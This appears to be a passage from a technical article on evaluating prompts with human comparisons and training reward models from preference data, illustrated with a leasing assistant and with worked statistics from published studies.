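If raters agree 73% of the time on evenly matched prompts, their ratings have a correlation of 0.46. Five ratings on each of 20 messages then give about as much information as 35 independent ratings. The interval around a 60% win rate is 44% to 76%, whereas treating all 100 ratings as independent would give 50% to 70%. The developer can account for the correlation without the formula by averaging the ratings for each message and calculating the interval from the 20 averages.

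Extra ratings of the same message correct some individual errors. If errors are independent, a majority vote of three raters raises accuracy from 84% to 93%. Detecting a true rate of 60% then takes about 260 messages instead of 420, but it requires about 780 ratings, nearly twice as many as with one rater per message.

### Ties and more than two prompts

Suppose 100 comparisons produce 48 wins for prompt B, 32 for prompt A and 20 ties. Dropping the ties gives B a win rate of 60% (48 of 80), and counting each tie as half a win gives 58%. A test of whether the prompts differ can leave out the ties, since they favor neither prompt. The exact p-value for 48 wins against 32 is about 0.09.

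The choice of how to count ties matters more when ties are common. If B wins 6 comparisons, A wins 4 and the other 90 are ties, B's win rate is 60% when ties are excluded and 51% when each counts as half a win. Customers would hardly notice a change of prompt, which isn't clear from the 60% alone. Reporting wins, losses and ties separately avoids the problem.

Judging whether each reply is good enough to send requires a different comparison. Suppose raters find that both replies pass for 150 of 200 messages, only B's passes for 26, only A's passes for 14, and neither passes for 10. Prompt B's pass rate is 88% and A's is 82%. Only the 40 messages on which the prompts differ help to show which is better, and a split of 26 to 14 has a p-value of about 0.08. The developer cannot calculate this p-value from the two pass rates alone, so it is useful to keep the judgments for each message together.

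The Bradley–Terry model can combine comparisons among more than two prompts into one ranking. Suppose the developer adds prompt C, which keeps the date rule and restores the warm tone, and collects 100 comparisons for each pair. Prompt B beats A 60 times, C beats B 55 times, and C beats A 70 times. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make these results most probable. At those scores, each prompt's expected number of wins equals its actual number: 70 for A, 105 for B and 125 for C. If A's score is set to 0, B's is 0.48 and C's is 0.76.

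| Pair | Observed win rate | Win rate from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 60% | 62% |
| C against B | 55% | 57% |
| C against A | 70% | 68% |

The model fits these results well, because every difference is small compared with the chance error in 100 comparisons. A large mismatch could mean that preferences form a cycle.

The model also compares B and C indirectly, through their results against A, which here adds as much information as about 46 more direct comparisons. The interval for C's win rate against B is still 49% to 65%, so C's first place is uncertain. With many prompts, the developer doesn't have to compare every pair, as long as a chain of comparisons connects them all. It makes sense to drop the prompts that are clearly losing and use the remaining comparisons on the leaders.

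### Finding out what to change

Someone has to read the replies to find out why a prompt loses, because a win rate doesn't show the reason. OpenAI's *Building resilient prompts using an evaluation flywheel* (2025) describes a method for reading them, adapted from a course by Shreya Shankar and Hamel Husain, and uses an apartment leasing assistant as its example.

The developer starts with about 50 failing conversations and writes a short description of each error, without fitting it into categories. OpenAI's examples include a viewing time that wasn't available, an original appointment left in place after rescheduling, a list of amenities in one block of text, and a broken link to a floor plan. Qualitative researchers call this open coding. In the next step, axial coding, the developer groups the descriptions under broader headings. The first two errors become scheduling problems and the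 other two formatting problems. Counting the failures in each group shows which problems are most common. In OpenAI's illustration, scheduling accounts for 35% of failures and formatting for 10%.

Fifty failures is a reasonable number to start with. A type of error that makes up 5% of failures has a 92% chance of appearing at least once among 50, but one that makes up 1% has only a 39% chance. If an error accounts for 35% of the 50 failures, the 95% confidence interval is about 22% to 48%, so the developer can tell a large problem from a small one but can't rank two of similar size. Because these percentages are shares of failures, the developer needs a random sample of all conversations to learn how often customers run into each type of error.

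The severity of a problem matters as well as its frequency when deciding what to fix. Sending a customer to a viewing that doesn't exist is worse than giving them an untidy list. Some problems also can't be solved by changing the prompt. An assistant with no access to the viewing calendar will keep offering unavailable times however firmly the prompt forbids it, and a broken link has to be repaired. Grouping failures by cause can be more useful here than grouping by topic, because it separates missing instructions from missing data.

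Once the developer knows the main problems, a program or an LLM judge can count some of them. OpenAI's example uses one automatic check for formatting and another that compares the times offered with the correct availability. The guide also suggests generating extra test messages when real ones are scarce. Asking a model for more examples tends to produce similar messages, so the developer first lists how messages vary, such as by channel, purpose and type of customer. The model then writes a message for each combination, for example a text message from a prospective resident who wants a viewing. Adding slang, mistakes or irrelevant details makes the messages harder. Generated messages are good for finding faults, but a win rate measured on them may not hold for real customers.

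### When raters change their criteria

Reading outputs can change what a rater thinks a good output is. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine practitioners using EvalGen. This tool suggests criteria, asks the user to grade some outputs, and chooses automatic checks that match those grades. The participants needed criteria before they could grade, but grading also helped them work out their criteria. They added new criteria when they saw unfamiliar kinds of failure, and reinterpreted old ones to fit what the model produced. The researchers call this criteria drift. The study was small and qualitative, so it is good evidence that drift happens but doesn't show how often it changes a verdict.

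Drift makes earlier ratings hard to compare with later ones. Suppose the developer at first passes any leasing reply that gives the correct day of the week, and 80% of replies pass. After seeing several confused customers, the developer also requires the calendar date, and only 65% pass. If the developer rated all of prompt A's replies before this change and all of prompt B's after it, B would look 15 points worse even if the two prompts were equally good.

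If a rater's standard changes partway through, mixing the two prompts' replies together spreads the change across both. Comparing replies in pairs also helps, because the rater applies the same standard to both replies in a pair. The overall result still averages the old standard with the new one, so if the new criterion matters, the developer should rejudge the earlier replies.

Criteria drift is also a reason not to write a complete rubric before looking at any outputs. The developer can use one batch of messages to explore and revise the criteria as often as necessary, then finalize them before the final comparison. New criteria that come up during that comparison can go into the next round. OpenAI similarly treats the work as a cycle, since fixing the common failures reveals subtler ones.

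### Letting a program search for prompts

A program can produce hundreds of prompts, while a developer might write five or ten by hand. People can't compare hundreds of prompts with one another, so the program has to select which comparisons to request. Lin and colleagues designed APOHF (automated prompt optimization with human feedback) to find a good prompt from a small number of preferences.

The user first supplies a few examples of the task or a rough initial prompt, and a language model uses these to write a pool of candidate prompts. Another model converts each candidate into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small neural network h then learns to predict a score for each prompt from its embedding. After each human choice, the method retrains the network on all the choices so far to minimize:

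loss = −Σ log σ(h(winner) − h(loser)) + λ‖θ‖²

The first part, which follows the Bradley–Terry formula, is small when the network gives winning prompts higher scores than losing ones. The second part penalizes large network weights θ to reduce overfitting to a few choices. Because similar prompts have similar embeddings, a choice between two prompts also changes the predicted scores of prompts that nobody has compared.

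For the next comparison, the first prompt is simply the one with the highest predicted score. The second is the one that maximizes:

h(x) + ν × uncertainty(x)

The uncertainty is larger for prompts that differ from those already tried and from the first prompt of the pair, and ν sets how much weight it gets. For example, one candidate might have a predicted score of 1.1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, while another has a score of 0.7 and an uncertainty of 0.8. With ν = 1, the method chooses the second candidate because its total is 1.5 and the other's is 1.2, so the user sees something different. The model then answers once with each prompt, the user picks a reply, and the cycle starts again. At the end, the method recommends the prompt with the highest predicted score among those it has tried.

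On the 30 instruction-writing tasks with a simulated user, APOHF found better prompts than random search and two other methods did. The table gives the accuracy of the best instruction found at different points in three of these tasks.

| Task | At the start | Partway | Last reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the opposite of a word | 45% | 45% after 5 choices | 70% after 10 |
| Name the larger of two animals | 30% | 55% after 60 | 100% after 120 |
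| Classify the sentiment of a text | 0% | 0% after 60 | 90% after 120 |

On the sentiment task, a real user would have made 60 choices without any improvement. Unlike the simulated user, a person might well give up or start choosing carelessly. At 2.2 minutes per comparison, the pace in Popp and colleagues' study, 120 choices would take more than four hours, though choosing between one-word answers should be quicker.

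The other experiments also used simulated preferences. For image generation, the researchers picked one prompt's image as the user's ideal and scored the other prompts by how similar their images were to it. They also searched for a good reply instead of a good prompt, using a reward model trained on Anthropic's human comparisons to simulate the user. When asked what there is to do in Atlantic City, the language model first wrote a paragraph that scored 82. The search found another paragraph scoring 91 after ten choices and a numbered list scoring 180 after twenty. Lin and colleagues describe the list as well organized and detailed, but part of the increase could also come from the reward model giving higher scores to formatted text. The experiment can't separate the effect of formatting from that of a better reply.

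In tests of the method's parts, choosing pairs at random or setting ν to 0 made the results significantly worse, but setting ν as high as 10 did little harm. When the simulated choices became very noisy, the method lost its advantage over the others. This is a concern for the leasing assistant, because comparing two replies to one message is a noisy way to judge how two prompts handle all messages. The developer would probably need to base each choice on replies to several messages, which multiplies the work.

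### Reusing judgments that people have already made

Other methods avoid asking people again at every step. In *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (BPO), Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) started from existing datasets of human preferences. For each user request, they showed ChatGPT the preferred and rejected answers and had it rewrite the request to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. They trained a smaller model on about 14,000 of these rewrites to improve new requests before another model answers them. They report a 22% increase in win rate for ChatGPT and 10% for GPT-4, as judged by language models.

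BPO rewrites the user's message and leaves the developer's standing instructions unchanged. This suits a chatbot that receives vague requests. Added context could help the leasing assistant, but a rewrite that turns "two weeks from Thursday" into the wrong date would introduce an error before the assistant receives the message. BPO also learns from people's preferences in general datasets, which may not match what a leasing office wants.

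Yang, Zheng and Lin (2025), in *PLHF*, instead collected judgments for the particular task, but only once. Experts score a small set of outputs. An automatic prompt-rewriting program then adjusts the prompt of one language model, the evaluator, until its scores match the experts' as closely as possible. The same kind of program then adjusts the prompt of a second model, the responder, to raise the evaluator's scores, so the experts don't have to judge each new version.

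The adjustment matters because a general-purpose model may not share the users' standards. In one of the researchers' examples, a chatbot responded to a request for an easy math problem with a sum about Sarah's seven apples and John's three. GPT-4o rated the response 9 out of 10, but the target users rated it 5 because the problem was far too easy.

The most informative test used a commercial assistant that writes database queries for banks. Experts at the company labeled 10 good and 20 bad answers for tuning and judged the final results. GPT-3.5, used as the evaluator, matched the experts' verdicts 53% of the time before its prompt was tuned and 73% or 80% afterward, depending on the rewriting program. Calling every answer bad would be right 67% of the time on a set with the same mix of good and bad answers as the labeled ones. The next table shows the responder's accuracy, calculated from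 the improvements that Yang and colleagues report for the two rewriting programs, DSPy and TextGrad.

| What guided the search | Accuracy with DSPy | Accuracy with TextGrad |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 74% | 74% |
| Exact match with a known answer | 74% | 60% |
| Similarity to a known answer | 82% | 76% |
| GPT-4o as the evaluator | 78% | 76% |
| PLHF's evaluator | 88% | 88% |

Thirty labels therefore seem to have helped a lot, and a weaker model tuned to the experts' judgments was a better guide than untuned GPT-4o. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the test set had only 100 queries, all for one product. Exact matching did badly with TextGrad, probably because a question can have several correct queries.

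The results on three public datasets, one of customer dialogues and two of student essays, are weaker evidence. The original raters weren't available to judge new outputs, so the researchers replaced them with GPT-4o using a tuned prompt. They built this replacement with DSPy, in much the same way as PLHF's own evaluator, which may have favored PLHF. PLHF's gains on these datasets ranged from about 3% to 9%.

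### OpenAI's prompt optimizer

OpenAI offered a commercial version of this idea. The developer uploaded a dataset of inputs, generated an output for each and marked the outputs, and the optimizer then wrote a new prompt. According to OpenAI's *Prompt optimizer*, it could use Good/Bad ratings, written critiques, the developer's own categories and the results of automatic checks. The guide recommends combining a rating with a detailed critique, and writing a separate, narrow check for each property the prompt gets wrong. A "Bad" rating alone doesn't show whether the fault was, for example, the date or the tone. OpenAI's *Getting started with datasets* says a developer who doesn't know the subject should have an expert mark the outputs.

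The optimizer could run on as few as three rows of data, each with at least one human mark or automatic result, but if a prompt fails on 20% of messages, three random rows will contain no failures about half the time. OpenAI warns that a new prompt can do worse than the old one on particular inputs and tells developers to review it before using it. The company gives no measured success rate for the optimizer.

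OpenAI planned to close the optimizer after little more than a year. In a 3 June 2026 update to *Introducing AgentKit* (2025), OpenAI announced that Evals, the platform behind the optimizer, would be unavailable from 30 November 2026. In mid-November, OpenAI listed Evals as read-only and recommended moving to Promptfoo, another evaluation tool. The day before the deadline, Infobae's *OpenAI cerrará el 30 de noviembre Agent Builder* (2026) still reported that the closure was due to go ahead.

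It is less certain whether Evals went offline that day. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI spegne Agent Builder* reports that Agent Builder, which was due to close the same day, did shut. But Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*, wrote on 1 December only that OpenAI had scheduled the Evals closure for 30 November, and Chinaz's *AI日报* says the evaluation tools became read-only. The optimizer therefore probably closed, but this is unconfirmed. Developers can guard against such changes by keeping their prompts, inputs, outputs, ratings and criteria in ordinary files, since Infobae notes that agent code exported from Agent Builder did not include the test cases stored in Evals.

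### Fitting a prompt to a few inputs or raters

The more prompts a developer tries, the more likely it is that the best result is partly due to luck. Suppose ten new prompts are all as good as the current one, and raters compare each new prompt with the current one 50 times. If the ten results are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one new prompt will have a win rate of 60% or more. On average, the best of the ten will have a win rate of about 61%, but on new messages its win rate will fall to around 50%.

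A prompt can also fit the test messages more literally. A developer who keeps adding rules for individual failures may end up with a prompt that handles "two weeks from Thursday" but mishandles "a fortnight on Friday". The rule about repeating every appointment could make the assistant bring up dates with customers who only asked about parking. Prompts written by programs can have the same problem. In Lin and colleagues' animal task, the instruction that scored 100% ended with a stray list of five animals, apparently left over from the examples ChatGPT had used to write it. The list did no harm there, but similar leftovers would be undesirable in a prompt for an assistant that talks to customers.

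The developer can avoid this by setting aside some messages at the start. With 400 messages, the developer could use 200 to read failures, revise prompts and choose a favorite, and keep the other 200 for one final comparison with the current prompt. Two hundred comparisons are just enough to detect a true 60% win rate with accurate raters. Each group of near-duplicates, and each customer's messages, should stay in the same half, or the final test will contain questions the developer has already seen. If the new prompt loses and the developer uses the results to revise it, the next test needs new messages.

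Raters need the same treatment, because a prompt can win just because it suits the one or two people who judged it. Suppose individual raters' true win rates for prompt B vary around the average with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of two raters will typically be off by about 7 points, however many replies they read. With ten raters, the error falls to about 3 points. An interval calculated only from the number of messages omits this error. The final comparison should therefore include people who had no part in developing the prompt, preferably some from the leasing office and some who resemble its customers. A live test can then show whether customers respond as the raters did.

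A prompt is also fitted to a particular model, so a rule that corrected one model's habits may be unnecessary or even harmful with its replacement. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and advises developers to run representative requests on both the old model and its replacement and compare the outputs. A developer who has kept the messages and criteria from an earlier comparison can use them again to compare the two models' replies.

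## Training a reward model on human comparisons

A training record for a reward model has three parts: an input, the output a rater preferred and the output the rater rejected. For the leasing assistant, the input is the request to see the two-bedroom apartment two weeks from Thursday. The preferred output offers Thursday 22 October, and the rejected one offers Thursday 15 October. The record doesn't include the rater's reason, so only a large number of records can show whether raters tend to choose replies for their dates, tone or length.

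### The network and its loss

A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens and represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Its last layer normally turns this list into a probability for every possible next token. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues took a version of GPT-3 that had already learned from demonstrations and replaced that layer with one that outputs a single number. In a common design, this number is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list at the last token, after the network has processed the whole input and output. The InstructGPT reward model had 6 billion weights, even though the largest policy had 175 billion, because the smaller size saved a lot of computation and training at the larger size could be unstable.

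The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, comes from the Bradley–Terry formula. If r is the reward model's score for an output, the formula gives each label the probability σ(r_preferred − r_rejected). If the N labels are independent, the probability of all of them together is the product of these N numbers, and the best weights are those that make the product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without changing which weights are best. Reversing the sign and dividing by N gives the loss:

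loss = −(1/N) × Σ log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

If the reward model scores the reply with the correct date one point above the other, it gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss for this record is −log(0.73), or 0.31. If the rater had misclicked and chosen the other reply, the probability of that choice would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31.

| Score gap | Predicted probability | Loss if the label agrees | Loss if the label is reversed |
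|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.01 | 5.01 |

A label that contradicts the current scores also changes them more than one that agrees. Each label pushes on the gap between the two scores with a strength of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to that label. At a gap of 1, an agreeing label widens the gap with strength 0.27, and a contradicting label narrows it with strength 0.73. At a gap of 3, the strengths are 0.05 and 0.95, so one contradicting label cancels about twenty agreeing ones.

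### All pairs from one ranking

A ranking of nine outputs gives 36 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled the comparisons from all rankings into one dataset. A single pass through it made the reward model overfit, meaning it fitted the training labels without improving on new ones. Each output in a ranking of nine appears in eight comparisons, so one pass could adjust the weights eight times on the same text, using labels that aren't independent.

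The team's solution was to put all the comparisons from a ranking of K outputs into the same training step:

loss for one ranking = −[1 / (K(K−1)/2)] × Σ log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

The network now scores each of the nine outputs once, and subtraction gives the 36 differences between their scores. Treating every pair separately would require scoring each output eight times. The fraction at the front gives every ranking the same total weight, so a ranking with 36 comparisons doesn't count six times as much as one with 6. Ouyang and colleagues report that the overfitting stopped and that accuracy on comparisons outside the training data improved a great deal.

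### Preference strength, ratings and thumbs-up labels

The basic loss treats "much better" and "slightly better" alike. Developers can keep the difference by subtracting a margin m from the score gap:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected − m)

With m = 1 for "much better", the loss at a gap of 1 is 0.69 instead of 0.31, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. Meta trained the reward models for Llama 2 with a margin of this kind in 2023. The drawback is that a mistaken "much better" distorts training more, since at the same gap a reversed label gives a loss of 2.13 instead of 1.31.

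A reward model can be trained to predict a 1-to-5 rating, with the loss (r − rating)². If a rater gave a reply 4 and the model predicts 3.2, the loss is 0.64. Training on ratings fixes the level of the scores, so the developer can set a minimum score for sending a reply. But it also makes the scores depend on how strict each rater is. If a strict rater gives the correct leasing reply 3 and a lenient one gives the wrong reply 4, the reward model learns to score the wrong date higher. If each rater had compared the two replies instead, their strictness would have cancelled out.

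In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on ratings and on comparisons. The rating version learned from 569,000 records that covered up to 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence. Most records had ratings for only some of the qualities, and the loss skipped the missing ones. The comparison version learned from 273,000 comparisons. Because the network needs target scores, the researchers gave every preferred output a score of 0.5 and every rejected one −0.5, which treats all preferences as equally strong. The rating version averaged 66.2 across six test scores and the comparison version averaged 65.8, so neither format had a clear advantage, although the rating version had about twice as many records.

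When people give a single output a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the reward model's score r is converted into a probability of approval, σ(r). The loss is −log σ(r) for a thumbs-up and −log(1 − σ(r)) for a thumbs-down. A score of 1 predicts approval 73% of the time, so the loss is 0.31 for a thumbs-up and 1.31 for a thumbs-down. These are the same values as for a score difference of 1 in a comparison, but here a score of 0 also has a meaning, which is that approval and disapproval are equally likely. Unlike comparisons, which judge replies to the same request, these labels reflect the request as well as the quality of the reply. If customers who ask about parking usually leave happy and those who ask about a lost deposit don't, the reward model will partly learn which requests please people.

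### Reversed labels

Suppose everyone agrees that the reply with the correct date is better, but misclicks reverse 10% of the labels. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the labels, at 90%, which requires a gap of log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, between the two replies' scores. If misclicks reversed 30% of the labels, the best gap would be 0.85. Random errors therefore shrink the gaps and increase the amount of data needed, but they don't change which reply scores higher as long as they affect fewer than half the labels. Errors concentrated on one kind of pair can reverse the order. If 60% of raters overlook the date and choose the warmer reply, which has the wrong date, the loss is lowest when that reply scores 0.41 higher.

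One way of allowing for errors is to put them into the formula. If raters reverse a label with probability ε, the probability that the label favors A is:

(1 − ε) × σ(gap) + ε × (1 − σ(gap))

Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of answers are random, which is equivalent to ε = 5% because half the random answers happen to be right. At a gap of 5, the loss on a reversed label is then 2.9 instead of 5.0, so individual mistakes have less influence. The developer has to know or estimate ε, and this version uses the same value for every pair, easy or hard.

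Other methods try to find the bad labels and leave them out. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, compare each label with the reward model's predictions for outputs of similar meaning. At every training step, their method leaves out a fixed share of the labels, those that fit the predictions worst. They flipped 20% of the training labels in three datasets and tested on unflipped labels. Compared with ordinary training, their method reduced the average squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, a set of human ratings from Nvidia, and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety judgments. Fifteen other methods for handling noise also reduced the error on all three datasets, but by less.

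The researchers had added these errors themselves at a known rate, and the method worked best when the share of labels it left out was close to that rate. Pan and colleagues also accept that it may fail when wrong labels follow a consistent pattern. In the leasing example, if most raters reward warmth and miss the date, the few correct labels look out of place, and the method would discard them. Stiennon and colleagues' experience with real raters is another reason for caution, since leaving out less confident judgments made their reward model worse.

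### How much noise public datasets contain

Pan and colleagues also estimated how many labels in five public datasets might be wrong.

| Dataset | Labels | Records | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Safety judgments by people and a language model | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | Ratings by people | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Ratings by a language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.1% |
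| HH-RLHF | Comparisons by people | 321,600 | 125,334 | 39.0% |
| SHP | Preferences inferred from Reddit votes | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a free program that looks for mislabeled data. Its method trains a classifier on one part of a dataset, uses it to predict the labels of the rest, and flags a record if the classifier confidently predicts a different label. Pan and colleagues call the flagged records potentially noisy and say little about how they ran the program. A flag shows that the rater and the classifier disagree, but the classifier may be the one that is wrong, particularly on unusual inputs. A rater whose tastes are in the minority will also have honest answers flagged.

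The two high figures are probably due in large part to the format of the data. The paper treats each output as a separate record with its own label, and 321,600 is twice the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF's public training set. If the classifier received one output at a time, it had to predict whether a rater had preferred that output to another that wasn't in its input. Raters sometimes reject a good reply because the other is better, or choose a poor one because the other is worse, so many correct labels would look like mistakes. This problem doesn't arise for the three datasets with low figures, because they contain judgments of single outputs.

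Reward models' results also suggest that 39% is not the error rate. If 39% of HH-RLHF's labels were wrong at random, even a perfect reward model would match only 61% of held-out labels. On held-out comparisons from Anthropic's public data, Sharma and colleagues' formula with 23 features matched 71.3% of the labels, and a reward model with 52 billion parameters did about as well. Errors that follow a pattern could explain this, since a model can learn to predict them. But such errors would be biases that raters share, and a tool that looks for odd labels is badly suited to finding those. Wang and colleagues cite an agreement rate of about 63% for Anthropic's data. If raters' errors are independent, that would mean each rater is wrong about 25% of the time.

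A low share of flags doesn't show that raters agree, either. Wang and colleagues examined repeated ratings in HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer. On a scale from 0 to 4, raters' helpfulness scores differed by at least two points for 43.5% of outputs. For 24.3% of outputs, some raters gave low scores and others gave high ones.

### Training on divided votes

If several raters judge the same pair, the developer can train on the share of votes instead of the winner. With v as the share that prefers output A, and the gap as A's score minus B's, the loss is:

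loss = −[v × log σ(gap) + (1 − v) × log(1 − σ(gap))]

If three of four raters choose A, this soft label is 0.75 and the loss is lowest at a reward gap of 1.1. A majority label would be 1, the same as for a unanimous vote, so training would keep widening the gap. A tie gets a label of 0.5, so the developer can keep it in the training data.

A soft label near 50% still can't show whether raters find the replies equally good or are sharply divided. Some reward models therefore predict a spread as well as a mean for each output. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use a version in which an output's value varies along a normal curve with mean r and standard deviation s:

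P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If A's mean is 1 point higher than B's and both standard deviations are 0.5, raters should prefer A 92% of the time. If both standard deviations are 2, they should prefer A 64% of the time.

Comparisons alone can't determine the means and spreads, because doubling them all, or adding a constant to every mean, leaves the predicted probabilities the same. Fang and colleagues solve this with two extra yes-or-no labels per output, one for whether it meets a low standard of quality and one for whether it meets a high standard. Suppose the standards are set at 0 and 1, and an output has an 84% chance of meeting the low one and a 50% chance of meeting the high one. Only a mean of 1 and a spread of 1 fit both figures. If the chance of meeting the low standard were 69%, the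 mean would still be 1 but the spread would be 2.

Fang and colleagues tested the idea with small reward models of 3 billion weights. They used about 8,000 pairs from MultiPref and about 20,000 from HelpSteer3, two datasets with several judgments per pair. The table shows the share of pairs that each model ordered correctly on two public tests, RewardBench and the human-preference part of PPE.

| Training method | MultiPref: RewardBench | MultiPref: PPE | HelpSteer3: RewardBench | HelpSteer3: PPE |
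|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Soft label | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Mean and spread | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and spread, with the extra quality labels | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

Soft labels beat majority labels in three of the four columns. Predicting a spread did not improve on soft labels in three of the four columns until the researchers added quality labels. Even then, the model trained on MultiPref scored lower on PPE than the one trained with plain soft labels. A DeepSeek language model produced the quality labels used in the last row, because the datasets had none from people. Some of the gain may therefore come from the strong model's quality labels rather than from predicting a spread. The main comparison can't separate these effects because the simpler reward models didn't receive the same extra labels.

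A normal curve has only one peak. If half the raters give a reply 0 and half give it 4, the curve centers on 2, a score that nobody gave. Wang and colleagues' network can represent several peaks. It uses diffusion, a technique better known from image generation, to refine a random number in steps into one plausible score. It repeats this 32 times, and the distribution of the resulting scores represents the range of opinion.

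The resulting distributions follow human disagreement loosely. On HelpSteer2, the network's helpfulness scores formed separate groups for 63.2% of the outputs on which raters were polarized, but also for 37.6% of those on which raters were within a point of each other. The scores therefore often split when raters largely agreed. The network's distributions for helpfulness were closer to people's ratings than a single average distribution used for all outputs was. For correctness, they were closer on one measure of distance and slightly further away on two others.

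The spread seems most useful for deciding when to ask a person. When Wang and colleagues set aside the 30% most uncertain decisions, accuracy on the rest rose by an average of 2.8 points across five tasks with known answers, and by 4.6 to 7.3 points on a test of helpfulness and harmlessness. Using the spread to rank outputs, by subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each mean, improved results by less than 0.4 points in every setting.

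### What one score loses

Suppose that 60% of the leasing office's customers slightly prefer a short reply, while 40% need a longer one because it says whether the apartment has step-free access. If raters resemble the customers, the short reply wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher score. The comparisons record which reply each person chose, but not how much the choice mattered to them. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that Bradley–Terry training on such pooled data ranks outputs the way a Borda count does. This voting rule gives an option a point for each rival it beats on each ballot, and the winner may not be the option with the highest average benefit.

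Pooling can also produce preferences that no set of scores fits, even if every rater is consistent. For example, three equal groups of raters might rank three replies A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of all raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) works through a case with the same proportions. Each win rate of two thirds requires a score gap of log 2, or 0.69, so the gaps from A to B, B to C and C back to A would have to add up to 2.08. For any three scores, though, those gaps add up to 0. The best-fitting reward model gives all three replies the same score, which predicts 50% for every pair, so its scores don't show that each group has a clear favorite.

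Dong and colleagues also show that the gap between a reward model's loss and the best possible loss has two parts. One comes from treating different outputs as the same, and the other from preferences that no single score can fit, such as cycles where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. A network that represents outputs in more detail reduces the first part but can increase the second, because it reveals cycles among outputs that a less detailed network treats as the same. In experiments with jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total gap was often smallest at a medium level of detail. The rise at high detail presumably reflects limited data or limits on the scoring layer, since a reward model free to assign any scores could ignore the extra distinctions and do no worse than before.

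More comparisons from the same mix of people won't remove a cycle. A developer can train a separate reward model for each group, or give the model information about the rater, but someone still has to decide whose preferences the assistant should follow for a particular customer.

### Testing a reward model

The basic test of a reward model is how often it gives the preferred output the higher score in comparisons it hasn't trained on. To check whether their model had learned only the tastes of the people who labeled its data, Ouyang and colleagues divided the raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. Accuracy was 72.4% on raters whose judgments the model had trained on and 69.6% on the others. The drop is small, but all the raters were hired and trained the same way, so the result is weak evidence about people in general.

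Whether 72% accuracy is good depends on how reliable the labels are. The raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A perfect reward model would match about 84% of their labels if their errors were independent, but only about 73% if they disagreed only on pairs where they were guessing. In the second case, the actual model's accuracy was close to the maximum possible.

A reward model can also score well on held-out comparisons by copying raters' biases. Oprea and Bâra trained ten models on HH-RLHF, and from the text alone none reached 0.74 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score rose to 0.84 when the models were also given each reply's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the input and whether it was a refusal. These features help predict what raters chose, but a reward model that relies on length to do so may be less useful for training.

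Public tests are meant to avoid this by using answers whose quality is better established. RewardBench 2, from 2025, covers factual accuracy, instruction following, mathematics and safety, among other areas. Most of its questions come with four answers, only one of which is acceptable, so guessing would score about 25%. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of 21 reward models and LLM judges, scores ranged from 45.5 to 78.2. A model that scores well on RewardBench 2 can still do poorly on other tests. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, a reward model that predicts a range of scores, reached 76.7 on RewardBench 2, close to the top, but only 52.3 and 53.4 on two tests that involve picking the better of two answers, where guessing scores 50.

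Developers mainly want to know whether a better reward model produces a better policy. Wang and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter language model with three different reward models and tested each result on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks. The original model scored 59.4.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Average of six test scores | MT-Bench after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 66.5 | 62.3 | 71.5 |
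| DRM-Multi (the diffusion model) | 65.6 | 66.2 | 74.8 |
| FsfairX | 62.9 | 64.3 | 73.6 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score produced the weakest policy. The average over six scores ranked the three reward models in the same order as their policies, but with only three models this would happen by chance one time in six. All three policies improved by at least 12 points, so the choice among these reward models mattered much less than using one at all.

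Fang and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Among their reward models trained on MultiPref, the one with majority labels was more accurate on RewardBench than the one with soft labels (75.9% against 71.7%). But when they used each to train a policy, the majority-label model soon began to make the policy worse, as judged by a larger reward model that stood in for human opinion. The two models did about equally well at choosing the best of several outputs. An accuracy test is therefore a reasonable way to reject a poor reward model, but the developer still has to train a policy and have people compare its outputs with the old policy's.

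### More data or better data

Two datasets from 2025 differ greatly in size and in how much they rely on human judgment. Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference contains just over 40,000 comparisons, all judged by people, covering general questions, science, programming and tasks in several languages. Skywork trained its Skywork-Reward-V2 models on about 26 million comparisons. People checked a small part of that data, and language models sorted the rest, using those judgments as a guide.

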